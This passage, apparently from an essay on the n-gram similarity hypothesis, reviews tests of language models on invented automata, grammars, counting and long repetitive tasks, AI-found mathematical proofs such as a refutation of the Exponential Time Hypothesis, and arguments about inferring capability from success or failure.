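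One such automaton works like a house with three rooms, numbered 0, 1 and 2. A visitor starts in room 0. The letter a means staying put, b means moving to the next room (from room 2, back to room 0), and c means moving on by two rooms. Only room 0 is accepting, so the output is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The string "abbbbb" goes like this:

| Letter | a | b | b | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
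| Room | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the output task, the prompt contains 30 letters, each followed by its output except the last, and the model has to supply the missing output. For the short string above, the prompt would be "a1b0b0b1b0b" and the right answer would be 0. In the completion task, the prompt contains 30 accepted strings of ten letters each, then the first five letters of a new string. The model has to add one to five letters that make an accepted string.

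Gupta and colleagues compared the models with n-gram predictors that use only the prompt. Given "a1b0b0b1b0b", a 5-gram predictor takes the last four characters, "1b0b", finds them earlier in the prompt, and copies the 0 that followed. A 4-gram predictor looks only for "b0b", which appears earlier once before a 0 and once before a 1. It uses the more recent match and wrongly predicts 1.

The test included 25 language models. Most received only a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. Five, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5, also received a prompt that asked for steps before the answer, and the table gives the better of each model's two results.

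| Method | Completion | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every three-state automaton | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| 6-gram predictor | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| 4-gram predictor | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| 2-gram predictor | 83.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| o3-mini | 81.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| Random letters, or always the same output | 53.3% | 68.9% |

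Every model did worse than the 4-gram predictor on both tasks. On the completion task, none did better than a method that ignored the new beginning and added an ending common among the examples (84.7%).

### Weak learning or an unfamiliar task

Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language, though their control experiment suggests a narrower conclusion. When the prompt explained that a three-state automaton had produced the outputs and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5's accuracy on the output task rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, matching the accuracy of trying every automaton. o3-mini reached 92.4% when the prompt described the automaton as a house with rooms. The string version of the hypothesis can't explain the improvement, because the letters and digits were no more familiar than before and the answer was still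 a single digit. The task version can, because textbooks contain many exercises on finite automata and the new prompt identified the task as one of these.

GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, did no better with the explanation. On the completion task, GPT-5 improved to 87.5% with the story about rooms but fell to 66.0% with the technical description.

Without an explanation, the models learned from the prompt, but not very well. All but one beat always giving the same output. When Gupta and colleagues raised the number of examples from 30 to 600 for one 8-billion-parameter model, it beat the 5-gram predictor on the output task and roughly matched the 6-gram predictor. It also improved on the completion task, but never did as well as the 4-gram predictor.

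In its written reasoning about the three-room automaton, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that the letter a never changes the output, and that b or c always turns a 1 into a 0. These 3-gram rules determine the output in five ninths of the cases, and Claude was right in 93.5% of those. The other cases depend on whether the visitor is in room 1 or room 2, and there it was right 43.8% of the time, worse than chance. None of its 1,000 responses mentioned sums or remainders, although the automaton checks whether a sum is divisible by three. Claude behaved rather like an n-gram predictor, but one fitted to the prompt, so this is not evidence for the hypothesis, which is about n-grams in the training text.

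The languages are also less novel than they sound. A model is very unlikely to have seen any particular string of 30 letters, because there are about 2 × 10^14 of them. But Gupta and colleagues count only 78,786 different automata of this size, and they acknowledge they can't guarantee that most of these are absent from training text.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that had to infer the layout of a line or a grid from random walks in the prompt and then use it. Many reasoning models did much better than the open models, but they did not completely solve the task either.

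### More work with the same novelty

*Beyond Memorization: Testing LLM Reasoning on Unseen Theory of Computation Tasks* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.1 and two other models could build an automaton for a given language. The prompt defined the language, so the models didn't have to guess its rules. The models' failures persisted whatever the prompting strategy, and hints mostly corrected shallow mistakes. But the problems were both newly generated and structurally complex, so it is hard to tell whether novelty or difficulty caused the failures.

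Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, separated the two by making every problem new and varying only the amount of work. They generated 200 random grammars, each a list of rules for building strings out of parts, and asked models whether a given string could be built. A tiny grammar might have these rules:

- S → A B
- A → C A
- A → t23
- B → t4
- C → t30
- C → t24

The string "t30 t24 t24 t23 t4" belongs to this language. S becomes A B. Applying the second rule three times puts "t30 t24 t24" in front of the remaining A, which then becomes t23, and B becomes t4. The string "t30 t4" doesn't belong, because every A has to end in t23. GPT-4.1 mini solved a problem much like this one by working through the possible splits.

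The real grammars had up to 500 rules of each kind, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. Guessing would score 50%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 mini with 63.4% and o4-mini with 59.2%. Accuracy dropped quickly once strings reached a length somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols. On the largest grammars, every model was at or below chance. These models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

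The string version cannot explain these results, because the answer is always "yes" or "no" and a random string from an invented grammar is new whether it has five symbols or 50. The task version may explain part of them if small grammars look more like textbook exercises. But the models also mostly agreed on which grammars of similar size were hard, except for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which tended to answer "yes" to long strings. The models share much of their training text, but it is difficult to see how that text could make one random grammar more familiar than another of the same size.

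Petty and colleagues also looked at how the models went wrong. Standard methods for this problem take time proportional to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length means eight times as much work. The models wrote more as strings got longer until they reached about a tenth of their token limit, then wrote less as strings got longer still. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, switched from applying the rules to guessing from features such as the string's length. The reasoning of o3 and o4-mini is hidden, but their token counts rose and fell in the same way, so Petty and colleagues infer that they switched too.

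Training two small Gemma models on the task, using grammars, strings and correct answers, didn't significantly help either. This counts a little against the task version of the hypothesis, although the training included no worked solutions, and models of that size may be too weak to benefit.

### Errors as accumulating noise

If long problems fail even when short ones succeed, perhaps the model knows the method and simply makes mistakes. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, turned this idea into a formula for repetitive tasks such as adding long numbers or reversing a list:

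accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) ÷ Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, a standard function in statistics, and γ is its incomplete version. Their ratio is the probability that the total of several random errors stays below a threshold. The other terms are:

- c, the amount of material to process, such as the length of the list.
- r, the noise rate. The average squared error is rc² times the squared threshold, so accuracy falls steeply when c is around 1/√r.
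- q, the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, which is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. A larger q makes the fall steeper.

The formula is based on the idea that a transformer gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens at every step. These small errors do no harm until their sum is large enough to make the model pick a wrong token. Because the same faulty weighting applies at every step, Raju and Netrapalli assume that the errors reinforce one another and grow in proportion to length, which is why c is squared.

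With q = 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this formula, at r = 0.0001, with a model that has the same small chance of a mistake at each step. That chance is set so that the two have equal accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Accumulating noise | Independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

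Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The accumulating-noise curve fitted well in nearly every case, while a curve that assumes independent mistakes did not. For list reversal, the fitted value of r implies that accuracy falls steeply at around 61 items for Flash and 141 for Pro.

One of the tasks was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The prompt supplied a complete procedure, so the models did not have to find a method. It also shuffled the disks' labels, so they could not recite a known solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

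The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Pro's errors did follow the curve once the prompt prescribed a single method, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect that it otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the formula applies only when the model uses one method throughout, which is hard to know in advance.

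The noise account and the similarity hypothesis differ most clearly on the effect of length. There are 10^20 lists of 20 digits, far more than any training text could hold, so a model that reverses such a list correctly is already producing a new string. The noise account predicts that the model will succeed at 20 digits and fail at 200, but the strong string version of the similarity hypothesis gives no reason for this difference.

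They also make different predictions about odd wording that makes the relevant tokens easier to find. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash convert numbers to polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit was labelled with its place. The length at which accuracy falls, calculated from the fitted r, rose from about 7 digits to 16, and Flash outperformed Pro, which had an ordinary prompt. This method is presumably much rarer in print than long multiplication, so the graded string version would have predicted worse results, although nobody measured the overlap.

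But familiarity could still matter under the noise account, which doesn't predict r. Raju and Netrapalli fit r and q separately for each task and model. All three models were worse at adding binary numbers than decimal ones, even though binary addition has simpler rules. If the models have had less practice with binary numbers, that could explain their higher noise rate. Similarity might then determine where the curve lies, and a problem's length its position on that curve.

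### Counting until the count is lost

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) uses an even simpler task. The model receives a list such as "a, a, a, a" and has to report how many items it contains. Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the list length beyond which it stops being right more than half the time.

The median capacity across 205 models was 50 items and the highest was 627, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. Claude Fable 5 was right at every length up to 317, apart from a few isolated errors, then failed within a narrow range. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths a tenth the size of the capacity.

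A list of 60 a's has no short n-grams that a list of 40 lacks, and "60" is not a rare number, so resemblance to the training text can't easily explain why a model can count one list and not the other. Copying is even harder for the string version of the hypothesis to explain. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the sequence, both failed beyond a few hundred items, although text that repeats one letter is about as predictable as text can be.

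Familiar strings seem to matter in two ways. One model could count to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 with the section sign (§), which is much rarer as a separator. And when models lost count, they often gave a round number regardless of the true count. McCoy and colleagues' Bayesian argument would predict this, since a model with little information about the right answer should favor a common answer. But in a test of 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variation in counting capacity and the choice of symbols for only 6%.

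The abrupt collapse is also a problem for the noise formula. By a rough calculation, q would have to be around 140 for the formula to produce a fall from 80% to 20% over a tenth of the capacity, but Raju and Netrapalli's fitted values were all below 14. They did not test counting, and some other kind of noise might fit it. Measurements inside six open models suggest that the count fades unevenly across layers. Past the limit, early layers still contained a weakened signal that rose with the true count, but the last layers did not turn it into the right answer.

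Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, even though the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. But on a task about tracking objects as they swap places, reasoning raised capacity by a median factor of 4.6. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model can write down where an object is after each swap and use that to find its place again, whereas writing "37" partway through a row of identical letters doesn't show which letter was the thirty-seventh.

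Dai and Fan have also become more cautious about what their test means. In the first version, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), they tested 126 model variants and described rule-following as an illusion that disappears when a model's internal states run out. The newer version presents the link between counting and longer tasks as a hypothesis. It also reports that three models could run a small automaton and do other tasks at lengths well beyond those they could count, which would be unexpected if they were generally unable to follow rules.

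### Writing down the current position

If written notes help a model only when they record its progress through a problem, then training examples without that record should teach it much less. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, tested this by training small models on artificial problems.

One theory starts from the assumption behind n-gram models, that the next token depends only on a limited number of recent ones. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each with two possible moves that don't depend on earlier choices. This gives about a million complete solutions but only 40 moves, and two well-chosen examples contain all 40. A model that has learned the moves can combine them into solutions that weren't in its training data. In one experiment, small transformers trained on as few as one in 10^11 of the possible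 paths through an artificial network still gave reasonable probability to more than 95% of all possible paths.

This allows a weaker string hypothesis, in which each short step has to be familiar but the whole output can be new. Another experiment, by Nadgir and colleagues, supports it. They replaced the symbols in each block of a sequence according to a fixed code, which preserved the underlying structure but created many more visible transitions. The transformers then needed many more examples, evidently because they were learning the visible transitions rather than the simpler underlying structure.

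The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Some training solutions restated the equation after every operation (after subtracting 10 from both sides, for example, the equation is −4(2x + 13) = −132), while others listed only the operations. Nadgir and colleagues tested whether the trained models followed their own steps by sometimes inserting a random operation, such as adding 5 to both sides, which the model would have to undo.

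| Result | Equation restated after every step | Equation never restated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.3% | 58.7% |
| Share of correct answers that followed wrong steps | 0% | 16.6% |
| Problems solved with a 30% chance of a random operation at each step | 190 | 428 |

A model trained to answer without any steps scored 56.4%, so listing operations without the resulting equations helped very little. Restating the equation helped even when Nadgir and colleagues halved the number of training examples to allow for the longer solutions.

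The last row of the table is weak evidence for never restating the equation, because the model probably coped with random operations by relying little on its steps in the first place. Nadgir and colleagues call this pattern recognition, since the model seems to guess the answer from the whole problem. The model that restated every equation depended on the latest one. When Nadgir and colleagues replaced that equation with one from a different problem, the model tended to solve the replacement instead.

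The result was similar for stories, where the model had to answer questions about where a character would look for an object that someone else had moved. It scored 86.6% when it had learned to list everyone's beliefs and the objects' locations after each event, but 43.8% when it had learned to retell the events and describe only what each one changed. The retellings were shorter (a median of 648 tokens, compared with 852). But length can't be the main reason for the lower score, because another version used only 38 tokens to pick out the key sentences and scored 69.4%.

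It is less clear how far this applies to larger models, whose reasoning rarely states the current position so clearly. Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the prompt and their most recent tokens. With a window about a tenth as long as their usual reasoning, both kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on school mathematics problems and 80% on harder ones. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger one 80%. Most steps evidently needed only the recent text and the question. But the models had access to the question throughout, and an n-gram predictor with the same window would not.

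## New mathematical results

New mathematical proofs are hard to explain under the strong string version of the hypothesis, because a training text can't contain a proof that nobody has written. But someone first has to establish that a given proof is new.

### Erdős problems: old papers and new proofs

Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems that the site listed as open. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is not evidence that a model can produce a proof absent from its sources.

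The first widely accepted counterexample came in January 2026 with problem 728, which concerns when one product of factorials can divide another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao reported that users of Bloom's site had searched the literature and found similar results with similar methods, but no earlier proof. Within the limits of such a search, this rules out copying the whole proof, but the model could still have closely imitated earlier work.

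A solution to a famous problem is less likely to have already appeared in an overlooked paper. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid has almost 2n such pairs, and Erdős conjectured that the best arrangement would have only slightly more than a fixed multiple of n. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the conjecture. Specialists had worked on the problem for decades, so they are unlikely to have all missed an earlier solution.

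At the time, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch thought the success might be a rare "perfect storm", partly because the result was a counterexample and the mathematics it needed was known. He withdrew that view in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Gasarch, 2026), after OpenAI solved ten more problems in August. He also pointed out that the disproof required infinitely many counterexamples, which made it close to proving a general statement.

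### Knuth's three round trips

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, described a smaller result in much more detail in his note *Claude's Cycles*. The problem has m³ points, each labelled with three numbers (i, j, k) from 0 to m − 1. A move adds 1 to one of the numbers, wrapping from m − 1 back to 0, so three moves lead out of each point. Knuth wanted a general rule for dividing all the moves among three round trips that each visit every point exactly once.

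Knuth had solved the case m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m from 4 to 16. Neither had a general rule. Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6 and told it to record its progress after every program it ran. Claude made 31 attempts in about an hour. It tried simple formulas, exhaustive search and simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective. The random search solved particular sizes but gave no general rule. Claude then noticed a pattern in one of those solutions and found the rule below, where s is the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m.

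| s | Condition | Trip A increases | Trip B increases | Trip C increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| 0 | any other j | k | j | i |
| m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| m − 1 | any other i | j | k | i |
| Any other value | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| Any other value | any other i | j | i | k |

With m = 3, trip A begins 000, 001, 011, 012, 010 and returns to 000 after 27 moves. The rule works for every odd m above 1, and trip B is the easiest to check:

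1. Each move raises s by 1, so s returns to 0 after m moves. Call this a round.
2. In a round that starts at s = 0, trip B first increases j once, then increases i m − 2 times. Because the numbers wrap around, this lowers i by 2.
3. The last move of the round increases k, unless i is now 0, in which case it increases j again.
4. If m is odd, going down by 2 takes i through all m values in m rounds. In those m rounds, j increases m + 1 times, which amounts to an increase of 1.
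5. The trip therefore first returns to its start after m × m rounds, or m³ moves, and has visited every point.

If m is even, going down by 2 misses half the values of i, so trip B fails.

Stappers tested the rule for odd m up to 101. Knuth proved the rule correct and showed that exactly 760 rules of the same general form work for every odd m above 1. Claude did not solve the even case. Knuth calls the result a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

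Claude could not have copied the rule from Knuth, who had been working on the problem for several weeks without finding it. The case is less informative about next-token prediction alone, because Claude ran programs and used the results to discard bad ideas, and Stappers restarted it when it stopped.

### An algorithm that most of the literature assumed away

The October 2026 results concern 3-SAT, a problem about formulas such as

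(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

The question is whether the letters, or variables, can each be set to true or false so that every bracket is true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, but cleverer methods need fewer steps than trying them all. In August 2026 the problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* listed a record of about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n).

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It holds that researchers can lower the multiplier 0.386 only so far. Some fixed number c above zero exists such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power cn steps. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with algorithms whose running time is

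2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √log n)

for some constant C. The multiplier of n now shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. With C set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it shrinks like this:

| Number of variables | Multiplier of n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1.00 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.50 |
| 2^1024 | 0.31 |
| 2^65536 | 0.06 |

With the real constants, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the brackets in the formula above). The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so the algorithms have no practical use. The result still matters because hundreds or perhaps thousands of theorems about the difficulty of other problems assumed ETH. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these theorems still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older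 hypothesis from 1990.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's paper is dated 17 October. Both companies have Lean proofs.

These results are harder for the strong string version to explain than the Erdős and Knuth results, because the existing literature pointed in the other direction. A model that followed the usual text would have assumed ETH and derived something from it. Similarity to the training text also doesn't show whether a proof is correct. Changing one symbol in a 10,000-token proof changes at most three of its 3-grams, so the overlap with the training text moves by no more than 0.03 percentage points, but the change may invalidate the proof.

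### How much of the algorithm was already known?

Both algorithms count the assignments that make a formula true, and the basic method for doing that faster is old. Take the shorter formula

(x or y) and (not x or z)

We can count the solutions without checking all eight assignments, because y and z don't affect each other once x has a value. If x is false, y must be true and z is free, which gives 1 × 2 = 2 solutions. If x is true, y is free and z must be true, which gives another 2 × 1 = 2, for a total of 4.

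The order matters, since starting with y or z would have helped less. In a formula where everything is connected to everything else, no single order helps enough. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's algorithm gets around this:

1. It turns the formula into a network of tables, with a connection between every pair.
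2. It rewrites part of the network as a sum of simpler networks, some added and some subtracted. The total stays exactly the same.
3. It calculates each simpler network in whatever order suits that network.
4. It merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the smaller network.

Several of the ingredients have a long history. The algorithm handles formulas with many clauses by sparsification, which splits each one into many sparser formulas. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane published this method in 2001. Majdoddin's simplest version of the construction uses the eight-square identity, a nineteenth-century formula for multiplying sums of eight squares. Anthropic's 92-entry bibliography includes a survey of octonions, the number system behind that identity.

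Majdoddin, who wrote the paper with Claude, also compared the method with two standard approaches to such networks to test whether it was equivalent to an existing one. With three tables, it gives nothing beyond them. With four tables of the kind he studied, both standard approaches need at least N⁴ steps, where N measures the size of a connection, and the new method needs about N^3.93. The improvement is small, but no method of the older kinds can match it. It relies on recent bounds for matrix multiplication.

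Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted shorter proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false, as Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively but say that the main ideas were their own, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The refutation evidently didn't need an exotic new theory. Experts had most of what they needed for 27 years and did not find it, although the search must have been much easier once they knew that ETH was false.

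### The reply that only the combination is new

A defender of the hypothesis can use this history to apply Cunningham's decomposition clause to research. They can argue that every step of the proof resembles known mathematics and that the model has only put the steps together.

The reply describes the 3-SAT proof fairly accurately. It is less convincing for OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes the first reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of storing information with built-in redundancy), unlike the two codes researchers normally use for this purpose. But she was reading a badly written paper on the night of its release, and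 a defender of the hypothesis could answer that recursive codes in general are familiar.

The larger problem, as with Cunningham's clause in general, is that familiar steps don't explain how the model chose among them. Blind trial and error doesn't explain it either. If each attempt at a combination used only 100 tokens, Claude's 14 million tokens would have allowed 140,000 attempts. With 20 familiar moves available at each step, there are 160,000 combinations of four steps. Even if Anthropic had made a thousand such runs and reported only the successful one, the attempts would not have covered all combinations of seven steps. The model must have been much better than chance at choosing what to try.

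A defender of the hypothesis can say that the model learned to choose well by training on many proofs. That is plausible, and it fits the task version if "finding a proof" counts as one familiar task. But then the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that models learn to do new mathematics by studying old mathematics, as people do. Gasarch suspects that "99% of all theorems use math that is already known".

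According to Majdoddin, OpenAI's algorithm falls outside the class that contains Anthropic's, which makes it less likely that the two models reproduced the same unpublished idea. The algorithms are dated only a day apart, though, which suggests that models trained on much the same literature had become able to find a refutation.

### Does the weakened claim predict any failure?

The weakened claim is about models in particular only if it specifies problems that they will not solve. Fortnow came close to specifying one in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 4 November 2026), where he wrote that he still believed the P versus NP problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open, so his prediction has not been disproved.

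However, two related problems were solved within three weeks. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP and VNP are different. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had regarded this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computing the determinant of a large table takes relatively few additions and multiplications. The new proofs show that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

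The next day OpenAI proved that no method for multiplying two n × n matrices can be substantially faster than the one it had found in October, which takes about n^2.25 steps. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had never expected it to be much easier to prove any such limit above n² than to prove that P and NP are different. Neither result refutes Fortnow's prediction, but both make "AI cannot find new techniques" a weaker reason to believe it.

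A single famous problem is a poor test because it could stay open simply by being extremely hard. The problems that OpenAI's models failed to solve for its October release would be much more useful. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI solved 372 major problems, fewer than 10% of those it gave to its models, so it must have tried more than 3,700. Before seeing which ones the models had solved, experts could rate how closely each problem resembles others with known solutions and, separately, how hard it looks. If resemblance predicted success among problems of similar difficulty, that would be real support for the task version of the hypothesis. If it didn't, a defender of that version would have to explain why familiar steps were so often not enough.

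Unless someone rates in advance how closely each problem resembles the training text, the weakened claim fits every outcome. Some models answer altered puzzles as if they were the originals, which shows that resemblance can mislead them, but those failures don't help predict which open problems models will solve.

### What proof checkers and rewards select for

Lean accepts a proof if each step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules, regardless of how often its steps or phrases occur in print. If a model submits nine hundred attempts that look like textbook proofs but each contain an error, Lean rejects them all. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can likewise train the model to favor correctness over resemblance to published text.

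However, a checker can select only from what the model writes. A company with enough computing power can find a correct proof that a model produces once in a million attempts, but not one that it produces once in 10^39. Even with a perfect checker, resemblance to the training text may still influence which ideas a model tries first and how quickly it reaches a good one. In Knuth's problem, Claude's programs could reject a wrong rule for the three trips but could not produce the right one.

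People also have to check that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem, because Lean would accept a correct proof of a different one. Szeider checked the statement for OpenAI's refutation of ETH and found that it expresses the intended result correctly, with a slightly weaker bound on the running time that is still enough to refute ETH.

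## What the results say about whether a model has a capability

When a model decodes ordinary sentences but fails on shuffled ones, people often conclude that it can't really decode, meaning that it has no method that also works on new cases. They can infer this from the model's success, because it did well only on text that resembles its training text, or from its failure, because it did badly on unfamiliar text.

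### From success on familiar text

The inference from success has two premises:

1. The model succeeded on items that resemble its training text.
2. A model with no general method could have succeeded on those items by recalling text.

A model that succeeds when its output resembles its training text may still have a general method. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man, Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin has already seen every vase in the test with its label, a perfect score isn't evidence either way about whether he can spot a forgery, because he could get that score whether or not he was an expert.

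A model can also have both recall and a general method, as GPT-J may for arithmetic. To show that a model has *only* recall, a critic has to test it where recall can't help. The critic therefore can't argue from the model's successes alone, but also has to argue from how it fails on those tests.

### From failure on unfamiliar text

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out a careful version of the inference from failure, which they call the robustness strategy:

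1. If a model has a capability, it should succeed at any type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. The model fails at a task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere.

This is often good reasoning. Their example is a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorised reused questions.

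This approach has also worked on a language model. BERT, an older Google model, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Harding and Sharadin describe how researchers traced most of this success to three simple rules, such as answering "yes" when the two sentences shared enough words. When the researchers wrote examples for which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT did worse. This is strong evidence of shallow processing, because the researchers could use the rules to predict which examples BERT would get wrong. Finding only that scores fall on unfamiliar text is much weaker evidence.

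Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure doesn't count against a capability if an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having that capability. For example, models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, which could explain the mistake even if the model can count. People make comparable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" even though they know that the ark was Noah's.

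How far our confidence should fall depends on how often a capable model would fail the same test. Suppose we are undecided, at 50%, about whether a model can decode a cipher, and a model without the ability would always fail. If a model with the ability would fail 20% of the time, then one failure should lower our confidence to

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 17%

If the message splits into such awkward tokens that even a capable model would fail 80% of the time, a failure should lower our confidence that the model has the capability only to 44%.

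The alternative explanation still has to fit the results. A preference for likely answers, rather than awkward tokens, accounts for the gap between likely and unlikely sentences in the cipher tests. But people disagree about whether a model with this preference can really decode.

The conclusion also depends on how broadly a critic defines the capability, which Grzankowski and colleagues call the specificity problem. Failure on shuffled sentences is evidence against an ability to decode any message, but little evidence against an ability to decode English. Novelty raises a similar problem, because changing the names in a question may not make it new. Grzankowski and colleagues think critics should ideally be able to specify how much a question must change to count as new.

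Some critics argue from a model's training instead of its failures. They say a model can't be reasoning because its developers trained it only to predict the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is itself an arithmetic task, so training on prediction could well teach arithmetic. The n-gram similarity hypothesis is a better argument because it at least predicts which items a model will get wrong.

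### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance is the most general reason for caution about both inferences. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

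Performance doesn't always match competence. A student who cheats can do well without knowing the subject, and a student who knows it can panic and do badly. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models watch for the first problem but almost never for the second, and they describe several things that can hide a model's competence.

A model can fail a test of an ability it has because the test also demands something unrelated to that ability. For example, researchers can test whether a model is sensitive to grammar by asking it whether "every child has studied" is better than "every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often makes the model look better, because the model doesn't have to give an explicit judgement about grammar.

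A model can also fail because it does too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal step many times before it answers. It was asked what was too big when someone needed larger jars for their glow sticks. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The model and the question were the same throughout, so the early mistake didn't show that the model was unable to answer correctly.

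Finally, one process can interfere with another. A small network trained on clock-style sums can already have a general method for adding while memorised answers still lower its score on new sums, and the score improves once further training removes those answers. This interference is well understood. Under the base model lens, something similar happens with the car-wash question, where a habit gets in the way of a better method.

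The danger is that a defender can excuse any failure this way. For example, models have matched or beaten the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but they did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. The researchers concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the model to count positions, which models do badly unless they can run a program. This excuse is respectable because it can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, the drop in performance should disappear when the model can count with a program.

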